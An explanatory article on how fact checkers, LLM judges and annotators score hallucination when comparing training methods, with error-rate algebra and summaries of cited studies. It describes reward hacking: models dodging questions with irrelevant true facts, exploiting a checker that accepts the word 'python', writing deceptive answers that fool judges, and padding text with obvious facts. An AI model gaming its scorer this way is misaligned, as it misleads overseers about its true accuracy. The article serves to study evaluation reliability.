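# Choosing a fact checker, judge or annotator to score hallucination when comparing training methods

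## Hallucination scores, training methods and the three kinds of scorer

Large language models often hallucinate, meaning they state things that are false or that the document they are working from does not support. Developers use many methods of further training to reduce hallucination. To compare these methods, researchers give each trained version of a model the same questions and measure how much of its output is hallucinated. This requires a scorer to label outputs as hallucinated or not. The scorer can be an automatic fact checker, another language model acting as a judge, or a person.

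In the Meta paper *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with eight billion parameters, in stages to give more accurate long answers. Each version wrote biographies of the same 183 people. VeriScore, a fact checker that looks up each statement with Google Search, labelled the statements.

| Version | Hallucination rate | Supported statements per biography |
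|---|---|---|
| Base model | 74.1% | 10.3 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 63.5% | 8.9 |
| After supervised fine-tuning and DPO | 53.4% | 12.1 |

Each round of training appears to have cut the hallucination rate by about ten points. For this to be a real improvement, three conditions must hold. First, the prompts must be the same for all three versions, which is easy to arrange. Second, VeriScore must make mistakes at the same rates on all three sets of biographies, even though training changed their style and length, because unequal error rates can produce a false gain. Third, the rate must have fallen because the model gets more things right. The last column casts some doubt on this, since the model makes fewer supported statements after supervised fine-tuning than before. Dividing the columns suggests that it makes roughly 24 statements per biography, compared with about 40 for the base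 model, so a good part of the change comes from the model saying less.

A faster version of VeriScore had also picked the training examples, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge could tune the model to the checker's quirks. They had no human check because of the cost.

### Two meanings of hallucination

A hallucination is a claim in a model's output that is false, or that the given evidence or source document does not support. A claim can meet one of these criteria without meeting the other. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a document that says the 2024 Summer Olympics took place on Mars. A user asks where the games took place according to the document, and the model answers Paris. A scorer that checks claims against the world passes the answer, while one that checks them against the document flags it.

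Bang and colleagues define "hallucination" more narrowly still, as output that conflicts with the model's input or its training data, and use "factuality" for correctness about the world. On their terms, a model trained on data up to September 2023 that names Tokyo as host of the latest Summer Olympics makes a factual error but does not hallucinate. They separate the two because the remedies differ. Declining to answer when uncertain reduces a model's hallucinations but does not add to its knowledge. Outsiders can rarely inspect the training data, so Bang and colleagues have to assume that it includes Wikipedia, and they build their tests from Wikipedia.

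Studies of training methods use both halves of the broader definition. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, counted information that was absent from the input, on tasks such as summarization. Their InstructGPT models, early OpenAI models trained to follow instructions, made things up in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, counted factually incorrect claims, with Wikipedia as the authority. Percentages from the two studies are not comparable because they measure different things. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) notes in a review of benchmarks that the choice of definition directly shapes what a benchmark measures.

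### Claims, factual precision and abstention

A long answer is rarely true or false as a whole. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, found that an average ChatGPT sentence carried 4.4 separate pieces of information, and that 40% of its sentences mixed supported and unsupported ones. They therefore scored each piece on its own. Such a piece is a claim: a single checkable statement extracted from a longer answer. Factual precision is the share of claims that have support:

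$$\text{factual precision} = \frac{\text{supported claims}}{\text{all extracted claims}}$$

"Supported" always means supported by some chosen source. Min and colleagues chose Wikipedia, so a true claim that Wikipedia lacks counts against the model.

Precision alone cannot rank answers of different length. Suppose one biography contains 12 claims, of which 9 are supported, and another contains only one claim, which is correct. The short biography scores 100% and the long one 75%, even though the long one has nine supported claims. In their training reward, Chen and colleagues divide by the number of claims plus one, to avoid dividing by zero. That small change reverses the order, because the long biography then scores 9/13, or 69%, and the short one 1/2, or 50%.

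Length also affects precision when the model stays the same. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, asked GPT-4o for biographies of about 100 to about 500 words, changing only the length. Precision fell from 94.5% to 90.5% as the biographies got longer, apparently because the model used up its most reliable facts and turned to less certain details. A training method that only shortened answers from 500 words to 100 could therefore cut the hallucination rate from 9.5% to 5.5%.

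Abstention, where a model declines to answer, has a similar effect. FActScore, Min and colleagues' measure, leaves unanswered prompts out of the average. In their human-labelled data, InstructGPT answered almost all the biography prompts, while ChatGPT declined 14% of them. On the prompts each model answered, ChatGPT's precision was 58.3% and InstructGPT's was 42.5%. If a refusal counts as an answer with no supported claims, ChatGPT's lead shrinks from 16 points to 8. The fairer figure depends on how much harm a wrong biography does compared with a missing one. Min and colleagues recommend reporting the abstention rate and the average number of claims alongside precision, and a comparison that omits them is hard to interpret.

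### What each training method learns from

Names of training methods mix up two things that the survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026) separates: the algorithm that updates the model and the evaluator that decides which answers are better. The evaluator is the feedback source, meaning the person, model or pipeline whose labels, preferences or rewards a method trains on. The feedback source usually matters more than the algorithm when judging a hallucination result, because it may share blind spots with the scorer.

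Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce example answers, and the feedback source is whoever wrote or picked them. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to write demonstrations. Chen and colleagues sampled ten answers per prompt from the model itself and kept the one with the highest VeriScore precision, which makes a fact checker the feedback source. Accurate examples do not guarantee an accurate model. In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) let Llama-2 7B write biographies using retrieved documents, which raised its FActScore from 39.1 to 55.4. They then fine-tuned the plain model on biographies written this way, and it scored 35.7. They attribute this to the examples containing facts the model did not know, which taught it to state unfamiliar things.

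Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), or learning from human preferences, starts with people comparing answers. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues had labellers rank between four and nine answers to a prompt. They trained a separate network, the reward model, to predict the rankings, then trained the language model to produce answers that the reward model rates highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. The labellers are the source of feedback, and accuracy is only part of what they reward. Ouyang and colleagues prioritised helpfulness during training and asked labellers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluations. Lin and colleagues observe that standard rewards tend to favour longer and more detailed answers, which contain more false claims.

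RLAIF, reinforcement learning from AI feedback, keeps this procedure but takes the preferences from a language model. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) asked Google's PaLM 2 which of two responses to a text was better, and recorded the probabilities it assigned to the answers "1" and "2". They repeated the query with the responses in reverse order and averaged the two results. They estimate that such labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. In one experiment, the labelling model was the same checkpoint that training started from. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, describes the step as replacing the human preference probability with an AI proxy, and raises the question of how the proxy's bias affects what the model learns. The evidence on hallucination is thin. Lee and colleagues noticed summaries in which the RLHF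 model invented details and the RLAIF model did not, but a blind ranking of 70 examples, with accuracy among the criteria, showed no significant difference.

In self-rewarding training the model grades its own work. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, had a version of Llama 2 70B write four answers to each new prompt and mark each out of five. They trained it to prefer its highest-marked answer to its lowest, and then repeated the cycle with the new model. The feedback source is the model itself. Its marking scheme covers relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise, and no point on the scale depends explicitly on whether the claims are true. (The prompt does mention web search, which the model could not perform.)

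Direct preference optimization (DPO) is an algorithm, and its name leaves the feedback source open. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to train on pairs of a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$ without a separate reward model. For each pair the training minimizes

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

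Here $\pi$ is the probability that the model in training assigns to an answer to prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under the fixed reference model, usually the starting model. The symbol $\sigma$ denotes the logistic function, and $\beta$ controls how far the model may drift from the reference. The loss falls as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. It depends on truth only through the labels, so the claim "DPO reduces hallucination" is incomplete without saying who labelled the pairs.

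Tian and colleagues used DPO with preference pairs from two sources, FActScore and the confidence of a small language model. To measure confidence, they turned each claim into a question, sampled 20 answers, and took the share that agreed with each other. They used FActScore to score the results of both methods. On biographies by Llama-2 7B, precision rose from 70.1% after SFT to 89.5% with the FActScore pairs and 84.6% with the confidence pairs. The number of supported claims per biography rose from 12.2 to 17.1 with the FActScore pairs but fell to 11.3 with the confidence pairs.

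A fact checker can also supply the reward directly during reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a prompt, the checker scores them, and training makes the better-than-average ones more likely. Chen and colleagues had to speed up VeriScore from two minutes per answer to under five seconds for this. Their model reached a hallucination rate of 52.9% on the biographies, half a point below the DPO version in the table above. A model can score well on such a reward by evading the question with correct but irrelevant facts. In an early experiment, when asked who Leon Wildes is, the model gave his profession (immigration attorney) and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. Chen and colleagues responded by adding an LLM judge that compares each answer with one from the original model, so the reward then came from both a fact checker and a judge.

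### What each scorer works from and what it costs

A fact checker used for scoring is a pipeline that splits an answer into claims, retrieves evidence for each and labels each as supported or not. Its labels can only be as good as the evidence it finds, and a thorough search is slow. Zhao and colleagues found that FActScore costs about two cents and takes under a minute per answer, while SAFE, which runs several Google searches for every claim, costs 49 cents and takes almost 29 minutes when nothing runs in parallel.

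An LLM judge is a language model prompted or trained to grade an answer. It may be given a reference answer, a document or search results, or it may have to rely on what it learned in training. A judge that grades a whole answer in one call is cheap, but its errors can outweigh the saving. Min and colleagues had ChatGPT label claims without any evidence and compared the results with human labels. People gave PerplexityAI, which uses a search engine, the highest precision of three systems, at 71.5%. The unaided judge ranked it last and ranked ChatGPT's own biographies first, giving them 90.1% where people had given 58.3%. With retrieved passages, the judge ranked the systems correctly. Judges are also the scorers most likely to have been used in training, because the same judging infrastructure serves both preference collection and evaluation, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*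 (2025), a book with the same title as the survey, points out.

An annotator is a person who labels claims or answers using the sources the instructions allow. Min and colleagues had annotators check against English Wikipedia, while Zhao and colleagues let them use the whole internet. Annotation cost Min and colleagues about $4 per biography. At that rate, human labels for the 6,500 biographies they scored automatically would have cost $26,000. Annotators also make mistakes, perhaps more often for some models than for others. In the biography study, pairs of annotators agreed on 96% of labels for InstructGPT but only 88% for PerplexityAI.

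The choice of scorer can change how large a training gain appears. Tian and colleagues trained Llama-1 7B with FActScore as the feedback source, then asked crowd workers to recount the errors in outputs from before and after training. On biographies, FActScore showed a 25-point gain in precision and the workers found 26. On medical questions, FActScore showed 27 points and the workers found 18. Crowd workers are not a perfect standard for medical claims, but if they were right, a third of the measured gain on that task did not exist. Ouyang and colleagues note in their acknowledgements that automatic metrics for TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that often elicit common misconceptions, had overstated the gains of models trained by reinforcement learning. Some researchers now take precautions. *Mask-DPO* (2025), for example, uses one factuality model to label the training data, then evaluates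 with both that model and FActScore to guard against reward hacking, in which a model learns to score higher without getting better. A second scorer helps only if it does not make the same mistakes, so anyone who runs or reads such a comparison still has to ask when the choice of scorer favours one training method over another.

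## How scoring errors create, shrink or hide a gain

Any scorer can go wrong in two ways. It can pass a claim that the model hallucinated, or it can flag a claim that is sound. Write $p$ for the true hallucination rate, $b$ for the miss rate (the share of hallucinated claims that the scorer passes) and $a$ for the false alarm rate (the share of sound claims that it flags). The scorer then flags $1-b$ of the hallucinated claims and $a$ of the sound ones, so the rate it measures is

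$$m = (1-b)\,p + a\,(1-p)$$

If a model hallucinates 300 of 1,000 claims, a scorer with a miss rate of 20% and a false alarm rate of 5% will flag 240 of the hallucinated claims and 35 of the 700 sound ones. It will therefore measure a hallucination rate of 27.5% when the true rate is 30%. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) uses the same calculation for automatic scorers of unsupported claims, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) uses it for LLM judges that mark answers right or wrong. The calculation covers only labelling errors. A fact checker that extracts the wrong claims adds further error.

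The measured rate minus the true rate is the scorer's signed bias for that model:

$$m - p = a(1-p) - bp$$

False alarms raise the measured hallucination rate and misses lower it. The two effects cancel when $p = a/(a+b)$, which is 20% for the scorer above. That scorer overstates hallucination for any model with a true rate below 20% and understates it for any model above. The example judge in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) passes 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones, so its break-even point is 25%. With this judge, a model that is wrong half the time would have a measured error rate of 40%, and a model that is wrong 5% of the time would have a measured rate of 13%. A researcher therefore can't correct every model's result by subtracting the same amount, even if the scorer's error rates are fixed.

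### Equal error rates shrink a gain

The identity is easier to use in a rearranged form:

$$m = a + (1-a-b)\,p = a + Jp$$

Here $J$ is Youden's J, one minus the miss rate minus the false alarm rate. A perfect scorer has a J of 1. A scorer that flags hallucinated and sound claims equally often has a J of 0 and is useless. If the scorer has the same error rates on two models, $a$ drops out when we subtract one measured rate from the other:

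$$m_1 - m_2 = J\,(p_1 - p_2)$$

The measured gain is the true gain times J. With a J of 0.75, a real fall in the hallucination rate from 30% to 20% is measured as a fall from 27.5% to 20%, which is 7.5 points instead of 10. The measured gain is smaller than the true gain but has the same sign, as long as J is above zero.

A scorer that shrinks a gain makes the method look worse than it is, so a researcher needs more claims to detect the gain. Detecting 7.5 points as reliably as 10 takes roughly $(1/0.75)^2$, or 1.8, times as many claims. At a J of 0.4 the factor is about six.

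Scoring errors can distort relative reductions much more than differences in percentage points. Clinical trials show this, because they also compare an imperfectly measured outcome between two groups. *Addressing Bias in Responder Analysis of Patient-Reported Outcomes* (Cappelleri and Chambers, 2021) reanalysed a trial of sildenafil (Viagra) in which a questionnaire classed 48% of treated men and 14% of men on placebo as having normal function. An earlier validation study had found that the questionnaire correctly classified 97% of men with normal function and 88% of men without it. Assuming the same error rates in both groups, Cappelleri and Chambers estimated the true shares at 43% and 2%. The correction increased the difference from 34 points to about 40, but it increased the ratio from 3.5 to almost 19, because nearly all the apparent successes on placebo were false positives.

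False alarms also shrink the measured gain when hallucination rates are low. Suppose training halves a model's rate from 2% to 1%. A scorer with a 5% false alarm rate and a 20% miss rate measures 6.5% before and 5.75% after, a reduction of only about 12%, because most of the claims it flags are false alarms on the 98% or 99% of claims that are sound. With no false alarms, it would measure a reduction of exactly half, whatever its miss rate.

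An imperfect scorer can overstate a gain, so researchers cannot assume that the true gain is larger than the reported one. Epidemiologists have warned against this assumption. Jurek, Greenland and colleagues (2005) point out in *Proper interpretation of non-differential misclassification effects* that bias describes the average estimate, and the result of any one study can fall above or below that average. *How far from non-differential does exposure or disease misclassification have to be* (2008) gives examples where error rates are only approximately equal between groups and the effect comes out too large. The same can happen with hallucination scores. If training cuts the true rate from 30% to 29% while the miss rate rises from 20% to 25% and the false alarm rate stays at 5%, the measured rate falls from 27.5% to 25.3%, more than twice the true gain.

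### Unequal error rates can create or hide one

Now suppose that training changes nothing. Both models truly hallucinate on 30% of claims, and the false alarm rate is 5% for both. The scorer misses 20% of the first model's hallucinations and 40% of the second's. The measured rates are

$$0.8 \times 0.3 + 0.05 \times 0.7 = 27.5\%$$

$$0.6 \times 0.3 + 0.05 \times 0.7 = 21.5\%$$

The second model appears to have improved by six points, and a paper could report that it hallucinates 22% less. In general, the measured gain equals the true gain plus the first model's signed bias minus the second's. The table shows the result for different combinations, with the value before training first in each pair.

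| What changes | True rate | Miss rate | False alarm rate | Measured rate | True gain | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination only | 30% → 20% | 20%, 20% | 5%, 5% | 27.5% → 20% | 10 | 7.5 |
| Misses only | 30% → 30% | 20%, 40% | 5%, 5% | 27.5% → 21.5% | 0 | 6 |
| Hallucination and misses | 30% → 25% | 20%, 40% | 5%, 5% | 27.5% → 18.75% | 5 | 8.75 |
| Hallucination and false alarms | 30% → 20% | 20%, 20% | 5%, 15% | 27.5% → 28% | 10 | −0.5 |

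In the last row, a good method looks slightly harmful. This could happen if training taught a model to state true but obscure facts that are missing from the scorer's source.

A scorer's miss rate can double even when nobody has changed the scorer, because the rate is an average over different kinds of hallucination and training can change the mix. Imagine a scorer that misses 10% of wrong dates and 50% of wrong descriptions. If three quarters of a model's hallucinations are wrong dates and the rest are wrong descriptions, the miss rate is 20%. If training reverses the proportions, it is 40%. A model that learns to be vague can score better in this way without becoming more accurate. Crayton similarly points out that when a scorer settles easy cases by rule and sends ambiguous ones to an LLM judge, its overall bias can shift simply because more cases go to the judge.

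Whether misses or false alarms matter more depends on the true rate, $p$. When two models have the same $p$, a difference in their miss rates changes the measured gain by $p$ times that difference, and a difference in their false alarm rates changes it by $1-p$ times that difference. At a true rate of 30%, ten points more misses produce a false gain of three points, while ten points fewer false alarms produce a false gain of seven points. At 70% the two figures swap. Misses matter more when the true rate is above 50%, and the measured rates in the opening table are all above that level. If the true rate there were 70%, a rise of about 14 points in the miss rate would be enough to produce one of the ten-point steps.

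Youden's J alone cannot rule out that scoring errors created, shrank or hid a gain. For example, a scorer might have a miss rate of 20% and a false alarm rate of 5% on one model, but 5% and 20% on the other. Its J is 0.75 on both, yet if both models have a true hallucination rate of 30%, it measures 27.5% for the first and 42.5% for the second. A comparison therefore needs both error rates for each model, which requires auditing each model's outputs.

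Epidemiologists call this problem differential misclassification, meaning that the error rates for an outcome differ between the groups being compared. Crayton traces the analysis to a 1954 paper by Irwin Bross and to work by Copeland and Greenland around 1980. The analysis is usually applied to a treatment, but it also suits a training method. *Addressing misclassification bias in vaccine effectiveness studies with an application to Covid-19* simulates the effect for a vaccine. Detecting 97.5% of cases among vaccinated people and 92.5% among the unvaccinated inflated the odds ratio for infection by 9%, which made the vaccine look worse than it was. Swapping the two detection rates lowered the ratio by 4%, which made the vaccine look better than it was.

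There is some direct evidence that language-model scorers have this problem. Crayton asked six models about 180 cities, films and scientists that do not exist, then applied different kinds of pressure in follow-up prompts. An automatic scorer labelled whether each response made an unsupported claim about the invented thing. In an audit of 288 responses, the scorer had a high overall F1 (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.916, but its false alarm rate ranged from 2.6% in one prompt condition to 33.3% in another. With only 48 responses per condition, a statistical test could not rule out that the underlying rates were equal.

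A second audit, on 300 matched cases, is more convincing because it tests the comparison itself. With the automatic scorer, a prompt expressing confidence in the model's knowledge raised the rate of unsupported claims by 9.3 points compared with a neutral request to reconsider. With a separate LLM rater, the increase was 2.3 points, not distinguishable from zero. The scorer had therefore overstated the effect by 7 points (95% interval 1.3 to 12.8). Two other comparisons had the same direction with both. The reference labels came from a language model rather than people, and Crayton compared prompts, not training methods. Still, training also changes how a model phrases its answers, and these results suggest that good overall accuracy does little to ensure that a scorer measures the difference between methods correctly.

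Fiedler checked judges against known correct answers and found a comparison that two of them reversed. On biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, Gemma 3 12B was truly 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judge Mistral Large scored Gemma 12.7 points below Qwen. The judge's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, barely better than guessing. A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, also ranked Gemma 3 below Qwen, although it belongs to the same model family as Gemma 3. In mathematics the true difference between the two models was only 0.3 points, yet Mistral Large scored Gemma lower than Qwen by 4.6 points. There the difference in J was small enough to be chance. A close result between two methods is therefore risky to trust even when an audit finds no clear difference in the scorer's quality.

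These examples compare different models, but the miss rate may well also differ between versions of one model, because training is supposed to make a model stronger and a stronger model's errors can be harder to catch. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies on errors in automatic reward checkers, cites an experiment in which a checker working without reference answers rejected 68% of a weaker model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's. The miss rate was therefore 32% for the weaker model and 83% for the stronger one. If both models had a true hallucination rate of 30% and the checker had a false alarm rate of 5%, this difference would produce a false gain of about 15 points.

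### Training can select for the scorer's mistakes

So far the error rates have differed for incidental reasons, but training can also cause the difference directly. A method that learns from a scorer's labels favours answers that the scorer rates highly, including some that it rates highly by mistake. If the evaluation makes the same mistakes, the measured gain will include them.

Suppose again that 300 of 1,000 claims are hallucinated, and that a checker misses 20% of hallucinations and flags 5% of sound claims. A researcher trains a model on the claims that pass, 60 hallucinated and 665 sound, and the trained model produces claims in the same proportion. Its true hallucination rate is 60/725, or 8.3%, so the true gain is 21.7 points. If the same checker evaluates the trained model and gives the same verdicts, it passes every claim, so its miss rate is now 100%. The measured rate falls from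 27.5% to zero, a gain of 27.5 points. A different checker with the same error rates but unrelated mistakes would measure 11.2%, a gain of 16.3 points, which is the true gain multiplied by a J of 0.75.

Real scores are often graded and not yes-or-no, and two scorers usually share some errors but not all. A small model covers that case. Let $V$ be the true quality of an answer, for example its factual accuracy. The training score is $V+E$ and the evaluation score is $V+E'$, where the errors $E$ and $E'$ are independent of $V$ but may be correlated with each other. Suppose training amounts to choosing answers with a high training score, and that all three variables are jointly normal. Then the expected values of $V$ and $V+E'$ both rise in a straight line with the training score. If selection raises the average training score by $d$, the true gain is

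$$\Delta_{\text{true}} = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(V)}{\operatorname{Var}(V)+\operatorname{Var}(E)}\,d$$

and the gain on the evaluation score is

$$\Delta_{\text{measured}} = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(V)+\operatorname{Cov}(E,E')}{\operatorname{Var}(V)+\operatorname{Var}(E)}\,d$$

Dividing the second by the first gives

$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{measured}}}{\Delta_{\text{true}}} = 1+\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(E,E')}{\operatorname{Var}(V)}$$

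If all the variances are 1 and the two errors have a correlation of 0.6, the ratio of measured gain to true gain is 1.6. When selection raises the training score by two units, true quality rises by one unit and the evaluation score by 1.6, so more than a third of the measured gain is false. The ratio is the same for mild and severe selection. It falls to 1 if the errors are uncorrelated, and rises to 2 if the training scorer also does the evaluation and repeats its errors exactly.

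The figure of 1.6 is an illustration, not an estimate for any real pair of scorers. It also rests on favourable assumptions. Errors are rarely independent of quality, and with yes-or-no labels they cannot be, since a scorer can miss a claim only if it is false. The assumption of normality is least reliable among the highest-scoring answers, which are the ones selected. The calculation also describes choosing among existing answers, while reinforcement learning can move a language model towards answers it almost never gave before.

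The formula still helps in interpreting results. In Tian and colleagues' medical experiment, the gain measured by FActScore, which was also used to guide training, was 1.5 times the gain measured by crowd workers. A moderate shared error could account for that difference. On biographies the two gains nearly matched, so using the same scorer for training and evaluation does not always inflate the result. The amount of inflation depends on how much the scorer's errors vary among the answers that training chooses between.

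A similar problem also occurs in epidemiology. *Challenges and pitfalls in analyzing, reporting, and interpreting health effects* lists dependent errors among the exceptions to the rule that measurement error weakens an association. Its example is a study that measures both exposure and illness with one questionnaire. People who overreport their exposure may also overreport their illness, which can make the two look linked when they are not. With hallucination scores, the usual reason to suspect dependent errors is that the judge and the feedback source are related models.

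The most important property of a scoring error is whether the model can learn to trigger it. Gupta and Joshi conclude that random errors mostly slow learning down. In one mathematics experiment they review, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72% on a test after researchers flipped the rewards for 40% of the training questions, compared with 76% with clean rewards. Unlike a random error, a systematic one gives the model something to repeat. In an arithmetic experiment from the same survey, the checker wrongly accepted any answer containing the word "python", and accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6% as the model learned to exploit this. A comparison that used the faulty checker for evaluation would have made the model look excellent.

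Switching judges may not reveal that a model has learned to exploit the judge it was trained against. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained models against judges that had learned from a larger judge's reasoning. The models learned to write deceptive answers that earned high scores from the larger judge and from another judge that had played no part in training.

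### An experiment with weak and strong verifiers

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) tracked the gap between a training score and an outside score during training. It used medical and science questions, not hallucination benchmarks. Each question had its own rubric, a list of criteria such as naming at least three symptoms of a disease. A language model, the verifier, marked each criterion as met or not met, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met.

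The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct four times, using a weak verifier (GPT-4o-mini) and a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B) in each of two subjects. All other settings were the same. To check the results, a panel of three models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6), none of them used in training, applied the same rubrics to the same answers.

Their main measure is the exploitation rate. Every 25 training steps, they took the criteria that the training verifier had newly credited and calculated the share that all three panel members rejected, weighting each criterion by its importance in the rubric. A rate of zero would mean that each new credit was backed by at least one panel member.

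| Run | Verifier's agreement with the panel before training | Exploitation rate | Reward and panel score during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, weak verifier | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% | Reward rose sharply. Panel score rose from 0.25 to 0.38, then slipped to 0.36 |
| Science, weak verifier | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% | Reward rose sharply. Panel score rose from 0.30 to 0.36, then slipped to 0.35 |
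| Medicine, strong verifier | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend | The two stayed close |
| Science, strong verifier | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend | The two stayed close |

With the weak verifier, the model improved at first. The panel score stopped rising by around step 250, but the reward kept rising and peaked at or near the end of training. Anyone who used the reward to choose a checkpoint would have picked one of the last, after the real progress had stopped. By then, the whole panel rejected about two thirds of the newly credited medical criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues got a similar result when they repeated the medical run with models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, so the problem does not seem to be limited to small models.

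An outside benchmark supports the panel's verdict. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors, the model trained with the weak verifier rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277. The model trained with the strong verifier ended at 0.316. GPT-4.1 graded the responses, so this check also relies on a language model.

The weak verifier was more often too lenient than too strict. Before training, it gave credit that the panel withheld on 10.3% of the medical criteria, and withheld credit that the panel gave on 6.8%. In science the figures were 19.8% and 4.4%. It typically erred by accepting answers that met only part of a criterion, crediting statements that the answer never made, or giving credit for being on the right topic. The strong verifier made the same kinds of mistakes in nearly the same proportions, but about a seventh as many. A better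 verifier of the same kind may therefore reduce a false gain without removing its cause.

The panel is a stronger reference, but it can still be wrong. Its members agreed with human experts about as well as experts agree with each other in comparable studies, and GPT-OSS-120B did about equally well. Both training verifiers and GPT-5.4 come from OpenAI. If they miss the same errors, the measured exploitation rate will be too low, because one panel member's approval is enough to clear a credit. Mahmoud and colleagues also trained each configuration only once, so they could not measure how much results vary between runs.

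In the medical run with the strong verifier, judges using the rubrics preferred the trained model to the original on 85.8% of prompts. When the same judges compared the answers without rubrics, they preferred the original on 78.4%. They rated the trained model's answers as more complete but less factually correct, and the average correctness score fell from 4.85 to 4.00 on a seven-point scale. The answers grew to almost three times their original length, and the number of incorrect claims rose too. Even a verifier that applied these rubrics almost perfectly could reward a model for hallucinating more, because about 90% of the rubric weight rewarded answers for including something and under 9% penalised errors or other unwanted content.

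## Choosing a retrieval-based fact checker

Researchers still use the retrieval-based fact checkers FActScore (2023), SAFE (2024) and VeriScore (2024), although newer ones have beaten them in several tests. These three extract claims, find evidence and calculate scores differently, so each can favour a different kind of trained model.

Suppose a model writes this about an invented botanist: "Maria Lindqvist is a Swedish botanist. She was born in Uppsala in 1951 and directed the Norrby botanical garden, which opened in 1912. Her warmth inspired a generation of students." The only error is the year of birth, which should be 1953. The table shows how each of the three checkers might score this text, based on how *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) describes their procedures.

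| Step | FActScore | SAFE | VeriScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extract claims | Everything, in small pieces (7 claims) | Nearly the same prompt (7 claims) | Verifiable claims only, with dates and places attached (4 claims) |
| Make them self-contained | No | A language model rewrites vague references | The extraction prompt includes neighbouring sentences |
| Remove irrelevant claims | No | Yes (6 claims left) | No |
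| Find evidence | The person's Wikipedia page | Five Google searches per claim by default | One Google search per claim, up to ten results |
| Precision | 4/7, or 57% | 4/6, or 67% | 3/4, or 75% |

FActScore marks the garden's opening date as unsupported because Lindqvist's page does not mention it. It also marks the remark about her warmth as unsupported, which no source could settle. SAFE's relevance filter drops the opening date. VeriScore finds the opening date on the web and does not extract the remark about her warmth. However, it keeps the birthplace and birth year in one claim, so the wrong year makes the whole claim unsupported.

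### Extracting claims

A fact checker that splits text into small claims can count one fact several times. Song and colleagues found that SAFE's method split a statement about a museum into four overlapping claims, starting with "Longwood House is a place". A model can therefore raise its precision by writing obvious or repetitive sentences.

In *CORE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained models to do that. They wrote a few biographies made of obvious facts and a few that repeated easy facts, had Mistral-7B-Instruct write many more in each style, and fine-tuned models on the results. The table gives the precision of Mistral's biographies before and after this training.

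| Checker | Ordinary | Obvious facts | Repeated facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 54.0% | 83.0% | 78.0% |
| FActScore with CORE | 49.6% | 36.2% | 21.9% |
| SAFE | 61.7% | 84.8% | 80.6% |
| SAFE with CORE | 61.3% | 29.6% | 14.5% |

Even GPT-2, a small model from 2019, reached 82.2% on FActScore after learning to write obvious facts. The experiment shows that precision can rise by almost 30 points while the text gets worse, though most training will not push a model this far toward obvious facts. CORE is a filter that runs between extraction and checking. It keeps only claims that do not imply one another, and gives more weight to claims that would surprise someone who knew only that the subject is, say, a person who exists. Jiang and colleagues did not compare the filtered scores with human labels.

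The extraction prompt can also affect one model's score more than another's. When Jiang and colleagues replaced FActScore's prompt with one that splits sentences more finely, the score for the ordinary biographies barely changed, from 54.0% to 53.9%, but the score for the obvious ones fell from 83.0% to 75.9%. Testing the new prompt only on the untrained model would have missed this drop.

*CREDENCE* (2026) compared its way of splitting claims with FActScore's on five public fact-checking datasets. Its accuracy was higher on all five, by 1 to 22 percentage points. CREDENCE gives a compound claim the verdict that most of its parts receive, so a claim with one false part out of three can still pass.

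FActScore also treats all claims as equally important, as does its open-source version, *OpenFActScore* (2025). *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) instead weights claims by how much they matter to the question. On questions with a single answer, weighted precision fell from 72.8% to 48.7% when the key information was wrong, and FActScore was less sensitive. When the key information was missing, weighted precision hardly changed (72.2%). Only recall, the share of the needed information that the answer contains, fell substantially, from 52.4% to 27.5%. A model that learns to leave out the central fact when unsure can therefore keep a high precision.

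### Context and relevance

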